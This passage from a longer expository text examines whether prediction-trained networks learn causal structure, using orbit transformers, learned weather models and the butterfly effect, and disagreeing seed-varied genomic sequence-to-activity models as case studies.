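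This is a natural shortcut for a network that learns only by predicting the next move, but it can't be a complete account of what such a network needs. A frog can jump left once from the second pad and twice from the third, so a predictor that never distinguished the two pads would make a mistake one move later.

### Ellipses or forces?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the bins were one reason the orbit network failed. Each bin starts out as a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn during training that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues tested how well Vafa's network had learned this with a linear probe, a linear model trained to read a quantity off a network's activations. From the numbers the network had learned for the bins, the probe recovered each coordinate with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit plotted with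 the recovered coordinates became a blurred cloud.

A network needs distances to compute gravity, so a poor map is a plausible obstacle. In small experiments with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the map's shortfall followed a simple rule:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Halving the number of bins cuts the shortfall by about 60%. With 7,000 bins, adding data helped less and less.

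The bins explain only part of the failure. Vafa's network predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers must have made good use of the coordinates in some form, and Liu and colleagues accept that the map could be nonlinear. They also trained new networks on continuous coordinates instead of bins. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding noise to the past positions during training trained the networks to correct such errors, after which they predicted better than networks with bins at every amount of data. But they still represented ellipses more precisely than forces.

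The context length, which is the number of past positions the network can use, changed this. Newton's law requires only the two most recent positions, which show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths on orbits around a star of constant mass (GM was always 1). They then used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities: the size and components of the force, and the lengths of the ellipse's axes along with a vector that gives its direction and eccentricity.

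| Quantity read by the probe | R² with context length 2 | R² with context length 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Parameters of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Context lengths in between gave intermediate results. Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context network Keplerian.

The two networks are only approximately equal in accuracy. The Keplerian network, which fits ellipses, makes smaller errors over long horizons. Liu and colleagues say this is because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between the networks by accuracy would therefore choose the Keplerian one.

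### What does a linear probe show?

The labels "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" rest entirely on linear probes. Li and colleagues warned that later layers may not use the information a probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the probe may detect something that merely correlates with the quantity of interest. A sufficiently flexible probe can also fit noise, although linear probes are less prone to this.

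Correlation is a particular problem with orbits. Because GM was always 1, the planet's position determines the force, and two successive positions determine the ellipse. Both networks therefore had enough information to compute both sets of quantities. The probes are still informative because neither the force nor the shape of the ellipse is a linear function of the coordinates, so the networks must have computed these quantities or something close to them.

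But the force could be a by-product of the prediction. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The acceleration is therefore roughly a linear combination of three positions. If a network's activations contain all three in linear form, a linear probe can recover the components of the force regardless of how the network predicts the next position. The approximation is poor when a planet passes quickly by its star, so this may not explain an R² of 0.999, but it shows why a high score can't establish that the network uses the force to make its predictions.

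In other networks, too, the information a probe can read may differ from the information the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. Probes could read the count from some final-layer activations, but replacing those activations did not change the answer. Replacing certain middle-layer activations did change the answer, although probes could read little about the count from them. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that in the language model Qwen3 14B, a probe could often recover a word's broader category, but the directions the probe identified only weakly affected the model's predictions.

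A low score is also hard to interpret, because a structure may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot recover (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). The scores of 0.9 are far from zero, and could mean that each network computes some of both models.

Changing the activations, as in the sentiment neuron experiment, gives better evidence of what a network uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes "amnesic probing", in which researchers remove the information that a probe found and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers using this method found that how easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the property mattered for the task.

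Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, had already used a test of this kind in physics. They trained transformers to predict a simple oscillator, such as a mass on a spring, and considered three numerical methods that the networks might be using. Probes found the characteristic quantities of all three methods in the activations, which was not enough to show which method the networks used. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also required that a quantity explain most of the variation in some of the activations, and that changing it there change the output as expected under that method. On this basis they concluded that the networks used the matrix exponential, which advances position and velocity exactly by multiplying them by a matrix.

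They developed the criteria on an easier task, in which a transformer sees pairs of numbers related by y = wx and predicts the next y. They edited the activations of 25 networks to represent w = 0.5. The outputs changed as intended in four networks, partly as intended in five, and not as intended in the other 16, although w could be read from the activations of many of the 25.

An experimenter could test whether the Newtonian network uses its representation of force to predict orbits by editing its activations to represent a force twice as strong, then checking whether the predicted path bends twice as much. If it did not, the network would be making its predictions in some other way. Liu and colleagues did not run this kind of test on their orbit networks.

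### Does fine-tuning reveal the original model?

The inductive bias probe avoids some of these problems because it measures a network's behaviour instead of reading its activations. Vafa and colleagues point out that when several descriptions of the state can be read from the activations, an ordinary probe cannot show which one the network uses. But the inductive bias probe trains the network further, so the results depend on that training as well as on what the network had already learned.

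In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analysed a type of network simple enough for exact calculation. They found four regimes of fine-tuning, which depend on the size of the initial weights and how it differs between layers. In two of the regimes, how the network generalises does not depend on its original training. The size of the initial weights also affected generalisation in image networks and in transformers trained on arithmetic. They did not study orbits, but their results leave open the possibility that a network learns Newtonian mechanics and still extrapolates badly after fine-tuning.

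Vafa's own Othello results support the same conclusion. Training a transformer on Othello did not improve its inductive bias scores. The score for treating identical boards alike was about 0.7 both with and without training, and the score for telling boards apart fell from 0.84 without training to 0.62 with it. Yet when both transformers had to learn which colour had more tiles on the board, the trained one reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%. The trained network had evidently learned something useful about the board that the scores did not reflect.

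The oracle also has an advantage over the network, because it receives the masses and velocities directly, whereas the network has to infer them from a list of positions. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the network on orbits for which it already had two correct answers, so that it could infer anything that stays constant, such as the masses, but it still did badly. They also found that the types of network with better inductive bias scores tended to do better on new Othello tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. The probe is therefore good evidence of how a network will behave when someone adapts it to new problems, but weaker evidence of how it computed its original predictions.

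In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that does not depend on fine-tuning. They trained transformers of about the same size on orbits with a single planet, then trained linear probes to read the planet's acceleration from the unaltered networks. In the four versions they report, the probes' error was about 99% of the error from always answering zero, yet these versions forecast orbits well. Accurate forecasts therefore don't require a linear representation of acceleration, although the networks may have represented it in some other form.

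### No one has disturbed an orbit

Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues simulated pushing a planet, changing a star's mass midway through an orbit, or adding a body that attracts the others. They tested the networks on new orbits, but a new orbit is still an undisturbed ellipse, even around a heavier star, so low error on such orbits is compatible with either model.

Christou and colleagues came closer by changing the star's mass, the eccentricity and the number of planets, but only from the start of an orbit. In one test they added a planet that exerted no force, so the original planet's true path stayed the same. The basic transformer's mean squared error rose from 5.5 to 197 AU². For a version that used positions relative to the star, the error rose from 0.7 to 5.0 AU², about what it would be if the planet were assumed to stand still. These networks had been trained on only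 one planet at a time, so they may have failed because the input was unfamiliar and not because they had a false model of gravity. Running the network separately on each star-planet pair removed the problem.

In another test, Christou and colleagues fine-tuned networks to predict forces and then doubled the star's mass. For the basic transformer, the average agreement between predicted and true force directions fell from 0.34 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect. But the direction of the force at a given position does not depend on the star's mass, so this score could not show whether the network had learned how mass affects the force.

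We can roughly predict how Liu's two networks would respond if someone pushed a planet onto a new orbit. The Newtonian network's context would soon contain only positions from the new orbit, which it should predict well if the training data included similar orbits. The Keplerian network's context would still contain dozens of positions from the old ellipse along with new ones, a mixture that never appeared in its training data.

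Doubling the star's mass would be a problem for both networks. The Newtonian network trained only with GM = 1 and cannot detect a change in GM from two positions, so it would keep predicting the old pull, even if it computes forces correctly for the original mass. Vafa's network trained on stars of many masses, so it could in principle infer the new mass from the planet's motion after the change. Finding out whether it does would take an experiment.

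## Weather models with and without the butterfly effect

Researchers have made small changes to the starting state of weather models and compared the results, a test that the orbit experiments did not include. Physics-based weather models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Learned models are neural networks that predict the weather a few hours or a day ahead, then use each prediction as the input for the next. They are usually trained on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past global weather from observations and a physics-based model.

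On standard scores, learned models match or beat physics-based ones. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2025) began running a learned system, AIFS ENS, alongside its physics-based one in July 2025 and reported gains of up to 20%. In ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, the learned system scores higher on most measures of accuracy and reliability in medium-range forecasts. But the ranking depends on the measure. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that the learned system predicts temperature near the ground better, while the physics-based one predicts near-ground wind speed better. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* describes a comparison in which two learned models were more accurate over all the weather of 2020, but a physics-based model was more accurate for heat extremes.

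### Why smaller errors grow faster

Every forecast starts from an imperfect estimate of the current weather, and the error grows. In a simple chaotic system, small errors grow at the same rate whatever their size. If they doubled every day, making the initial error 1,000 times smaller would add about ten days to the useful range of a forecast. With good enough measurements, people could predict as far ahead as they wanted.

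The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and the small ones change fastest. A smaller error therefore grows faster. Suppose halving the initial error adds one day to the forecast, halving it again adds half a day, and the next halving adds a quarter of a day. Further halvings will never bring the total gain to two days. Meteorologists often reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this accelerated growth and the limit it creates, although in everyday use the term means any sensitivity to small changes.

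*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how tiny errors grow. They first grow around rising moist air and rain, and within 6 to 12 hours two almost identical forecasts have unrelated clouds. Waves and the air flowing out of cloud tops then spread the differences over a wider area. After about two weeks, they have reached even the largest weather patterns.

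To measure this growth, researchers run an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. The spread of the ensemble is often expressed as its difference kinetic energy:

DKE = var(u) + var(v)

Here u and v are the east-west and north-south winds, and the variance is across the forecasts. If a model has the butterfly effect, DKE grows faster when the starting states are closer together.

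### How the two kinds of model respond

Selz and Craig ran ensembles whose starting states differed by only 0.1% of the usual uncertainty. They compared six learned models with ICON, a German physics-based model. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, two of the learned models, gave the clearest contrast:

| | ICON | Pangu-Weather and Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of DKE in the first 12 hours | about 100,000-fold on the finest grid | slow or absent |
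| Where the differences first grow | areas of rain | the same areas as in ordinary ensembles |
| Growth after two days | doubles about once a day | about the same |
| Limit on forecasts as the initial error shrinks | 12–13 days | none found |

Some of the other learned models did show fast initial growth, but it came from numerical noise. For FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, it disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the models on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. None of the six models reproduced the whole effect. A coarse version of ICON with similarly smooth winds still showed the effect, so the smoothness of the six models' winds does not explain their failure.

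The two kinds of model therefore give incompatible answers about how much further ahead people could predict large-scale weather if they measured today's weather 1,000 times more accurately. No one can rerun the real atmosphere with a tiny change to find out which answer is right. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based model on this question because the learned models disagree with each other and their errors grow in physically inconsistent ways.

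### Networks that predict the past

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of networks of the same design on the same data, one to predict the next day's weather and the other to predict the previous day's. They counted a prediction as skilful while its departures from the seasonal average correlated above 0.6 with the real ones. On reanalysis data, the forward network stayed skilful for 9.1 days and the backward one for 6.5 days, and neither showed the butterfly effect.

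Skill at predicting the past is surprising because solving the physical equations backwards fails almost immediately. In a metal bar, for example, a ripple of temperature fades in proportion to exp(−κk²t), where t is time, κ measures how easily heat spreads, and k is larger for narrower ripples. When the heat equation is solved backwards, the ripple grows in proportion to exp(κk²t). A ripple half as wide grows at four times the rate, so rounding errors at the smallest scales soon overwhelm the calculation.

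A backward network avoids this problem because it estimates what weather usually comes before the current weather, rather than solving the equations in reverse. Suppose that today's temperature, measured as a difference from its average, equals 0.8 times yesterday's plus random, normally distributed noise. Without the noise, we would find yesterday's temperature by multiplying today's by 1.25, and after ten such steps an error in today's reading would be about nine times as large. With the noise, and a stable climate, the best estimate of yesterday's temperature is 0.8 times today's, which is also the best estimate of tomorrow's. An error in today's reading therefore shrinks with each step back.

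Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. The small, fast motions missing from the training data act like noise on the large ones, and much of the irreversible mixing of heat and air happens at those missing scales. The motions that remain in the data are closer to reversible, but the past is still harder to predict than the future. The gap is widest in the tropics, where irreversible processes such as heating in storms are strongest.

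None of this implies that the future causes the past. In the temperature example, if someone warmed the air by one degree today, tomorrow would be 0.8 degrees warmer, but yesterday's temperature would not change. A backward network given the warmer reading would still estimate a warmer yesterday, because it uses the reading as evidence of yesterday's temperature, just as Vera and Tom use a week's sales to estimate that week's advertising.

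### What the training data leave out

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both the missing butterfly effect and the skilful backward predictions to coarse-graining, which means removing small or fast motions, or whole variables, from the data. They argue that coarse-graining also explains much of the learned models' accuracy. They tested this on the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations with 8 slow variables that represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones that represent small-scale motions. They trained 12 networks with the same design and loss function, half on only the slow variables and half on all of them. The time steps were 1, 5 or 10 times as long as the one used to solve the equations.

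The networks at the two extremes behaved very differently:

| | Slow variables only, longest step | All variables, shortest step |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error in the slow variables | lowest | about 7 times as large |
| Growth rate of tiny errors (true rate: 21.9) | 2.8 | 26.8 |
| Butterfly-like growth | no | yes |
| Predictions of the past | skilful | blow up |

The growth rates of the slow variables are given per unit of model time, which is equivalent to about five days of weather. The network trained on complete data was much closer to the true system in every respect except forecast accuracy.

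These results are strong evidence about the butterfly effect, since only the data and the time step differed between networks. They are weaker evidence about accuracy. When the time steps were equal, the networks that saw all the variables already made errors six to seven times as large in the slow variables after a single step. Extra inputs cannot make the best possible prediction worse, so these networks must have fallen further short of their best possible predictions, possibly because the slow variables were only 8 of the 264 quantities they had to predict. Part of the sevenfold difference may therefore come from a harder learning task rather than from the faster growth of errors.

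The same pattern appeared in Pangu-Weather, a real weather model with four separate networks that use time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1 hour, the period over which forecasts were skilful fell from 9.3 to 2.0 days, and small differences between starting states began to grow faster than large ones. A forecaster who chose between these networks by accuracy would pick the 24-hour one, which responds least like a physics-based model. Someone choosing between the orbit networks by accuracy would likewise have picked the one that fitted ellipses over the one that represented forces.

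This experiment also has a confound, because a one-hour network needs 24 times as many steps as a 24-hour network to cover the same period, and each step can add an error. Pangu-Weather's developers intended the shorter steps only for filling the gaps between longer ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the one-hour network has the real butterfly effect. The differences between its forecasts did not always grow first in areas of rain, and it produced too much variation at the smallest scales.

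Selz and Craig had proposed another explanation for the missing butterfly effect, based on the training data. Reanalysis contains errors about 1,000 times larger than the differences they tested, so a network could hardly learn from it how such small differences grow. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found the effect missing in networks trained on simulated climate data and on the slow variables of Lorenz 96. These data contain no observational errors, so coarse-graining is enough to remove the effect.

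### Models that produce their own ensembles

Most of these networks give a single forecast for each starting state. Other learned models produce a range of forecasts by adding random numbers to their calculations, and their training rewards a realistic spread. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using 50 forecasts from each for one starting date in June 2021.

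At scales of about 4,000 km and above, the spread grew realistically in all four models. At about 400 km, the spread of NeuralGCM-ENS started at less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's and did not catch up, whereas the butterfly effect would have made it do so. The other three models started with about as much spread at this scale as the physics-based ensemble, whose spread had already reached its maximum, so this comparison can't show how they would respond to tiny differences.

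Chen and colleagues also examined how energy moved between scales. In the physics-based ensemble, small-scale motions lost energy over several days, as expected if it passed to larger ones. NeuralGCM-ENS, which computes large-scale flow from physical equations, came closest to this pattern, but in GenCast and AIFS ENS, energy built up at small scales. AIFS ENS outperforms the physics-based ensemble on most scores but gets this part of the mechanism wrong, at least on the date tested.

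### Is the missing effect a defect?

For everyday forecasting, ignoring small, fast motions may be an advantage. A learned model can include their average effect on large-scale weather without simulating each one, and so avoid the errors that simulating them would introduce. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compare this to leaving out sound waves, which many physics-based models do because the waves take a lot of computing power to simulate and hardly affect the weather. But they point out that small, fast motions matter far more to the weather than sound does.

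Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the missing butterfly effect harms ordinary forecasts. Estimates of the atmosphere's starting state are still so uncertain that large errors dominate from the beginning, and both kinds of model handle the growth of large errors well. The butterfly effect would become the main obstacle only if that uncertainty fell to about a tenth of its current level. It may already matter in rare situations, such as widespread thunderstorms over North America.

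The defence is convincing for someone who only wants next week's weather. It doesn't help someone who uses the model to study how predictable the atmosphere is, since the answer depends on motions the model leaves out. Nor does it help someone who studies the effects of a lasting change in climate. *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators* (Falasca, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers warmed parts of the ocean in a learned climate model. The model gave the wrong size for the resulting change in how much heat the earth gains or loses, although such models often reproduce the usual statistics of the climate.

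Falasca studied the problem in a system with one slow variable and two fast ones. A network given all three variables reproduced their normal behaviour and response to a small push. A network given only the slow variable could come close to that variable's normal distribution, but its response to a push faded too slowly. When Falasca averaged the training data over short periods, the response became much more accurate. Coarse-graining can therefore make a model's causal predictions better or worse, depending on whether it suits the question.

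### Is changing a model's input an intervention?

A model's response to a changed input does not always show what the model implies about a disturbance in the atmosphere. A physics-based model carries any change forward through its equations. A learned model treats its input as an estimate of the weather and predicts what usually follows such estimates. When two inputs differ by much less than the typical error in its training data, the difference contains almost no information about the real weather. Selz and Craig point out that a perfectly trained network should then give similar forecasts for both. The network's response can be correct as a prediction from uncertain measurements but wrong about what a real disturbance of that size would do.

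A real disturbance would also affect clouds and small eddies that the input omits, and the other variables would adjust. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tested whether learned models make such adjustments by giving four of them perfect values for a single variable, such as temperature or wind, partway through a 60-day forecast. Two corrected their other variables sensibly, even in the tropics, but responses differed widely across the four.

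A change to the input can even improve a forecast by making up for a fault in the model. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), Vonich and Hakim searched for the starting states that gave the learned model GraphCast its best forecasts. The adjusted states cut GraphCast's ten-day error by 86% on average and extended its skill to about 30 days, but they never cut Pangu-Weather's average error by more than 21%. GraphCast's improvement therefore may not mean that the atmosphere itself is predictable for much longer than two weeks.

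In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then left the starting states unchanged and made a small correction to GraphCast's weights for each forecast. This reduced the ten-day error by about as much as changing the starting states had. We therefore can't tell from the accuracy of the corrected forecasts whether the original error came from the starting state or from the model, and Vonich and Hakim now doubt their earlier conclusion about 30-day predictability.

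To separate the two sources of error, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, and otherwise allowed only a correction to GraphCast's weights. Under this rule, the changes to the starting state alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, while the benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. Changes that help both models are more likely to be real corrections to the estimated weather. But they could still be compensating for a fault the models share, which only independent observations could rule out.

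## Genomic models that differ only in their random seed

The orbit networks and weather models differed in their design, training data or time step, and any of these could explain why their predictions diverged. Genomics researchers made a cleaner comparison with five networks that had the same design, data and settings, and differed only in their random seed. The networks predicted the activity of new stretches of DNA about equally well, but their predictions often differed on whether changing a single letter of DNA would make a gene more or less active.

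### What the networks predict

Human DNA is a sequence of about three billion letters, each A, C, G or T. A gene's expression is how actively a cell copies it into RNA, usually to make a protein. Proteins called transcription factors influence expression by attaching to short patterns of letters called motifs. A one-letter change in a motif can therefore raise or lower a gene's expression without altering the gene itself.

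A sequence-to-activity model is a neural network that reads a DNA sequence and predicts the results of laboratory measurements on it. One such model, Basenji2, reads 131,072 letters at a time. For each block of 128 letters, it predicts 5,313 measurements, which cover gene expression, transcription factor binding and other activity in many cell types. Developers usually train these models on a reference genome, a standard sequence for the species, and set aside some regions for testing.

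A network trained on the reference genome learns only from existing differences between regions. It can learn that one region is more active than another, but the two differ in thousands of letters, and its training data never include the same region with one letter changed. To predict the effect of intervening on a single letter, a researcher runs the network on the original sequence, replaces the letter, runs it again and takes the difference between the two outputs.

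Suppose two motifs, A and B, always occur together in the reference genome, and regions that contain them have 2 more units of activity than regions that don't. One network might assign 1 unit to each motif, and another might assign 3 units to A and −1 to B. Both are right about every region of that genome. But if a mutation destroys B, the first network predicts that activity will fall by 1 unit and the second predicts that it will rise by 1. Unlike Vera's and Tom's models, the two networks have the same causal direction, from DNA to activity, but they give B's effect opposite signs.

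### Five copies of Basenji2

Bajwa, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing uncertainty in predictions of genomic sequence-to-activity models*, trained five copies of Basenji2 that differed only in their random seeds. The seed set each copy's starting weights, the order of its training examples and which neurons the training procedure temporarily switched off. The copies were about equally accurate. On held-out regions of the reference genome, the predictions of two copies had a median correlation above 0.9 for every type of measurement. The copies also tended to agree on which parts of the surrounding DNA mattered for a gene's expression.

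The researchers then tested the copies on expression quantitative trait loci (eQTLs), which are DNA differences between people that are associated with higher or lower expression of a gene. Fine-mapping, a statistical method, had identified these particular variants as likely causes of the differences in expression. Each copy predicted whether a variant would raise or lower expression.

| Question | All five copies right | Copies disagree | All five copies wrong |
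|---|---|---|---|
| Is this held-out stretch active? (active gene starts only) | about 60% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Does this variant raise or lower expression? | 29% | 55% | 16% |

At least one copy was therefore wrong about the direction of the effect for 71% of the variants. The 55% includes every variant on which even one copy differed from the rest, so two copies picked at random would disagree less often than that. They would disagree on 22% of the variants if every split was four to one and on 33% if every split was three to two, compared with 50% if their predictions were random.

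Disagreement was more common when the predicted effect was small, so some of it may matter little in practice. But the copies disagreed on at least 40% of the variants in every type of regulatory region that Bajwa and colleagues examined.

Another experiment suggests where the disagreement comes from. Bajwa and colleagues inserted known motifs into the DNA near 100 genes, then changed one letter in each motif, choosing a change likely to disrupt it. In almost every comparison, the copies disagreed more often about the effect of the one-letter change than about the effect of the whole motif. This could be because the copies learned from the contrast between regions with and without a motif, which would have taught them little about a slightly damaged one.

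The copies also gave conflicting predictions of how gene expression differs between people. Bajwa and colleagues gave each copy the DNA surrounding 3,259 genes in 421 people. For each gene, they calculated the correlation across people between predicted and measured expression. For 2,181 genes (67%), the correlation was positive for some copies and negative for others. Two copies often had correlations of similar size but opposite sign, so one ranked people by expression in roughly the right order and the other in roughly the reverse order.

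Usually one to six variants accounted for most of the variation in a copy's predictions for a gene. In the genes where the copies' correlations varied most, these variants tended to be unique to one copy. When several copies did rely on the same variant, their predictions differed on whether it raises or lowers expression more often than in other genes. The copies therefore differed in which variants they modeled as affecting expression and in how they modeled those effects.

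### Different designs, the same problem

Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, tested Basenji2 and three models of other designs on the same people and genes. All four could predict which genes were more active than others, with average correlations across genes of 0.32 to 0.55. For differences between people in the same gene, the average correlation was close to zero for every model. For a given gene, the models agreed more about the size of this correlation than about its sign. Copies of a single model show the same pattern, so Bajwa and colleagues conclude that differences in design are probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

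*Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression* (Sasse, Ng and colleagues, 2023) found similar errors in Enformer, a larger model, using brain samples from 839 people. Enformer's predictions were significantly correlated with measured expression for 598 genes, but the correlation was negative for 195 of them (33%). It was 0.85 for the gene DDX11, where Enformer identified the same causal variant as fine-mapping, and −0.49 for GSTM3.

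In the same study, PrediXcan, a simple linear method trained on the genetic variants and gene expression of many people, made no significant predictions with the wrong sign. Data on human variation therefore contain information that Enformer lacked about the direction of variants' effects. But PrediXcan fits a separate formula for each gene and can't predict the effect of a variant missing from its training data.

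### How far have direction errors shrunk?

The errors have become much less common. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that reads a million DNA letters at a time and predicts several further kinds of measurement. The paper compares it with Borzoi, previously the best model for predicting how variants affect gene expression. *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* (Shen, 2025) compares AlphaGenome with Enformer on 300 genes in 953 people.

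| Test | Earlier model | AlphaGenome |
|---|---|---|
| Direction score on fine-mapped eQTLs (chance is 0.5) | 0.75 (Borzoi) | 0.80 |
| Share of eQTLs recovered at 90% accuracy on direction | 19% (Borzoi) | 41% |
| Gene–tissue pairs with a negative correlation across people | 55% (Enformer) | 28% |

The direction score is the chance that a model ranks a variant that raises expression above one that lowers it. The bottom row comes from Shen's counts of 3,430 gene-tissue combinations. Enformer predicted the sign no better than chance. AlphaGenome reversed some of Enformer's worst errors, raising the correlation for one gene from −0.81 to 0.82. But more than a quarter of AlphaGenome's correlations were still negative, and it did worse overall than simpler methods trained on individual people. Shen chose the genes to cover a wide range of difficulty, so the percentages may not hold across the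 genome.

A natural remedy is to train a network on the DNA and gene expression of many people. Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026) did this with Enformer and 400 genes in *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*. When they tested the network on randomly chosen new people for 200 of these genes, its average correlation across people rose from 0.06 to 0.28. On 670 genes left out of the additional training, it did no better than before, and many correlations were still negative. The network had learned the effects of particular variants without getting better at predicting the effects of new ones.

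Rastogi and colleagues found another case of equal accuracy with different causal accounts. On the first 200 genes, the fine-tuned network was about as accurate as linear methods like PrediXcan but relied on markedly different variants. The network's variants were more likely to lie where transcription factors bind DNA and more likely to be ones that fine-mapping had identified as causes, so its causal account was probably better.

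### Do copies of newer models still disagree?

None of these later evaluations repeats Bajwa's count of how often copies disagree about direction. Avsec and colleagues trained several copies of AlphaGenome with different seeds when they tested their design choices, but they report only the average and spread of the copies' scores.

Borzoi's developers trained four copies of the model. According to the supplement to *Predicting RNA-seq coverage from DNA sequence*, averaging the copies hardly improved accuracy on held-out DNA, raising the correlation from 0.74 to 0.75. But when the developers mapped how much each DNA letter mattered to the predictions for blood, the maps from two copies had a median correlation of only 0.53. One copy also missed some motifs with large measured effects that the average of the copies detected. These results suggest that the copies still disagreed substantially,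 but they don't show how often the copies disagree about direction.

### Too little data, or the wrong kind?

Bajwa and colleagues attribute the disagreement to model uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate. Here, that depends on what the new data contain. If motifs A and B always occur together, training on more regions will not make their separate effects identifiable. If some regions contain only one of the motifs, the effects may be identifiable, and the copies may disagree only because they were trained on too few such regions.

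In one respect, this problem is easier than the shop's, because a cell's gene activity does not normally change its DNA, and the network reads the DNA directly. A network trained on enough sequences, including many that differ by a single letter, could therefore learn the effects of variants by passive prediction. But a single genome contains few such near-copies, just as the controller's logs contained too few unusual actions.

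AlphaGenome's progress suggests that the older models did not capture some of the information in their training data. Its developers trained it on the human and mouse reference genomes, without data on how people's DNA varies, and it still predicts direction much better than Enformer. But part of the gain may come from the additional kinds of measurement in its training data, which are new information even though the DNA is the same.

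Other results suggest that more data may not be enough. Rastogi and colleagues found that training on more people did not improve predictions for unseen genes. Adding laboratory measurements of more than 200,000 variants didn't help either, although these came from real interventions. Each variant was tested in a stretch of only 200 letters of DNA. One possible reason for the lack of improvement is that the additional training mainly changed the network's last layers. When the researchers froze the earlier layers, the network did almost as well on the genes it had trained on. A network trained on such experiments from the start might benefit more.

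*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) compares the effects of changing the seed and resampling the training data in other networks, including some trained to classify small images. Changing the seed contributed more to the uncertainty of predictions. We would expect this result if the data allowed many solutions and the seed determined which one training found. It is only indirect evidence about DNA, where variants differ from the training data in their own way.

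### What can a set of copies reveal?

Training several copies of a model (a deep ensemble) is a useful test for hidden disagreement because it requires no new experiments. If two copies predict opposite effects for the same variant, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence. When all five copies of Basenji2 agreed on the direction of a variant's effect, they were right only about 65% of the time. The copies had the same data and design, so they could also make the same mistakes. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) similarly warns that, among networks that stand in for engineering simulations, copies that reach similar solutions will look certain even if their shared prediction is inaccurate.

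Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of averaging. If five copies were each right 60% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right 68% of the time. In Bajwa's study, a majority vote was at best marginally better than a single copy at predicting direction, and averaging the five copies did not substantially improve predictions about people.

Combining copies can also hide their disagreement. The released version of AlphaGenome is a single "student" network, trained to reproduce the predictions of an ensemble of "teachers". The developers randomly mutated the DNA during this training, so for sequences that no genome contains, the student learned from the teachers' predictions rather than from experiments. Training without the mutations lowered its direction score by 0.06. Users of the student cannot see where the teachers' predictions differed, and Avsec and colleagues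 say that estimates of the model's certainty would help.

In *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation*, Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues train a student network to predict both the average of ten teachers' predictions and how much those predictions vary. The student's estimates of this variation closely tracked the teachers' actual disagreement. Students trained with different seeds also agreed more than ordinary networks did about which DNA letters mattered. Their explanations are therefore more stable, but not necessarily more accurate, because the students were imitating an ensemble.

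Disagreement between copies can be more informative when combined with other clues. *gRely* describes a method that estimates whether Borzoi predicts the right direction of effect for a given eQTL. Among variants with small predicted effects, Borzoi's predicted direction was right 58% of the time overall and 76% of the time in a group that the method picked out. The most useful clues for these variants were the gene's expression level and a measure of how the signal was distributed across Borzoi's copies.

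### Are eQTLs a good substitute for experiments?

Most of these error rates use eQTLs as the ground truth, although eQTLs come from observing people rather than editing their DNA. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant with no effect on expression can be associated with higher expression because it lies near one that raises it. Sasse and colleagues point out that a network trained on a single reference genome gets no information about which variants people inherit together. Its predictions are therefore claims about causes, while the eQTL data may only show associations.

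In *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction*, Sun, Mews and colleagues (2026) tested Borzoi and AlphaGenome on blood samples from 668 African American, Caribbean Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people. For ordinary eQTLs within 3,000 letters of a gene's start, the models predicted the direction of the effect correctly only 50% to 55% of the time. They did much better on variants that fine-mapping had given at least a 90% probability of being causal.

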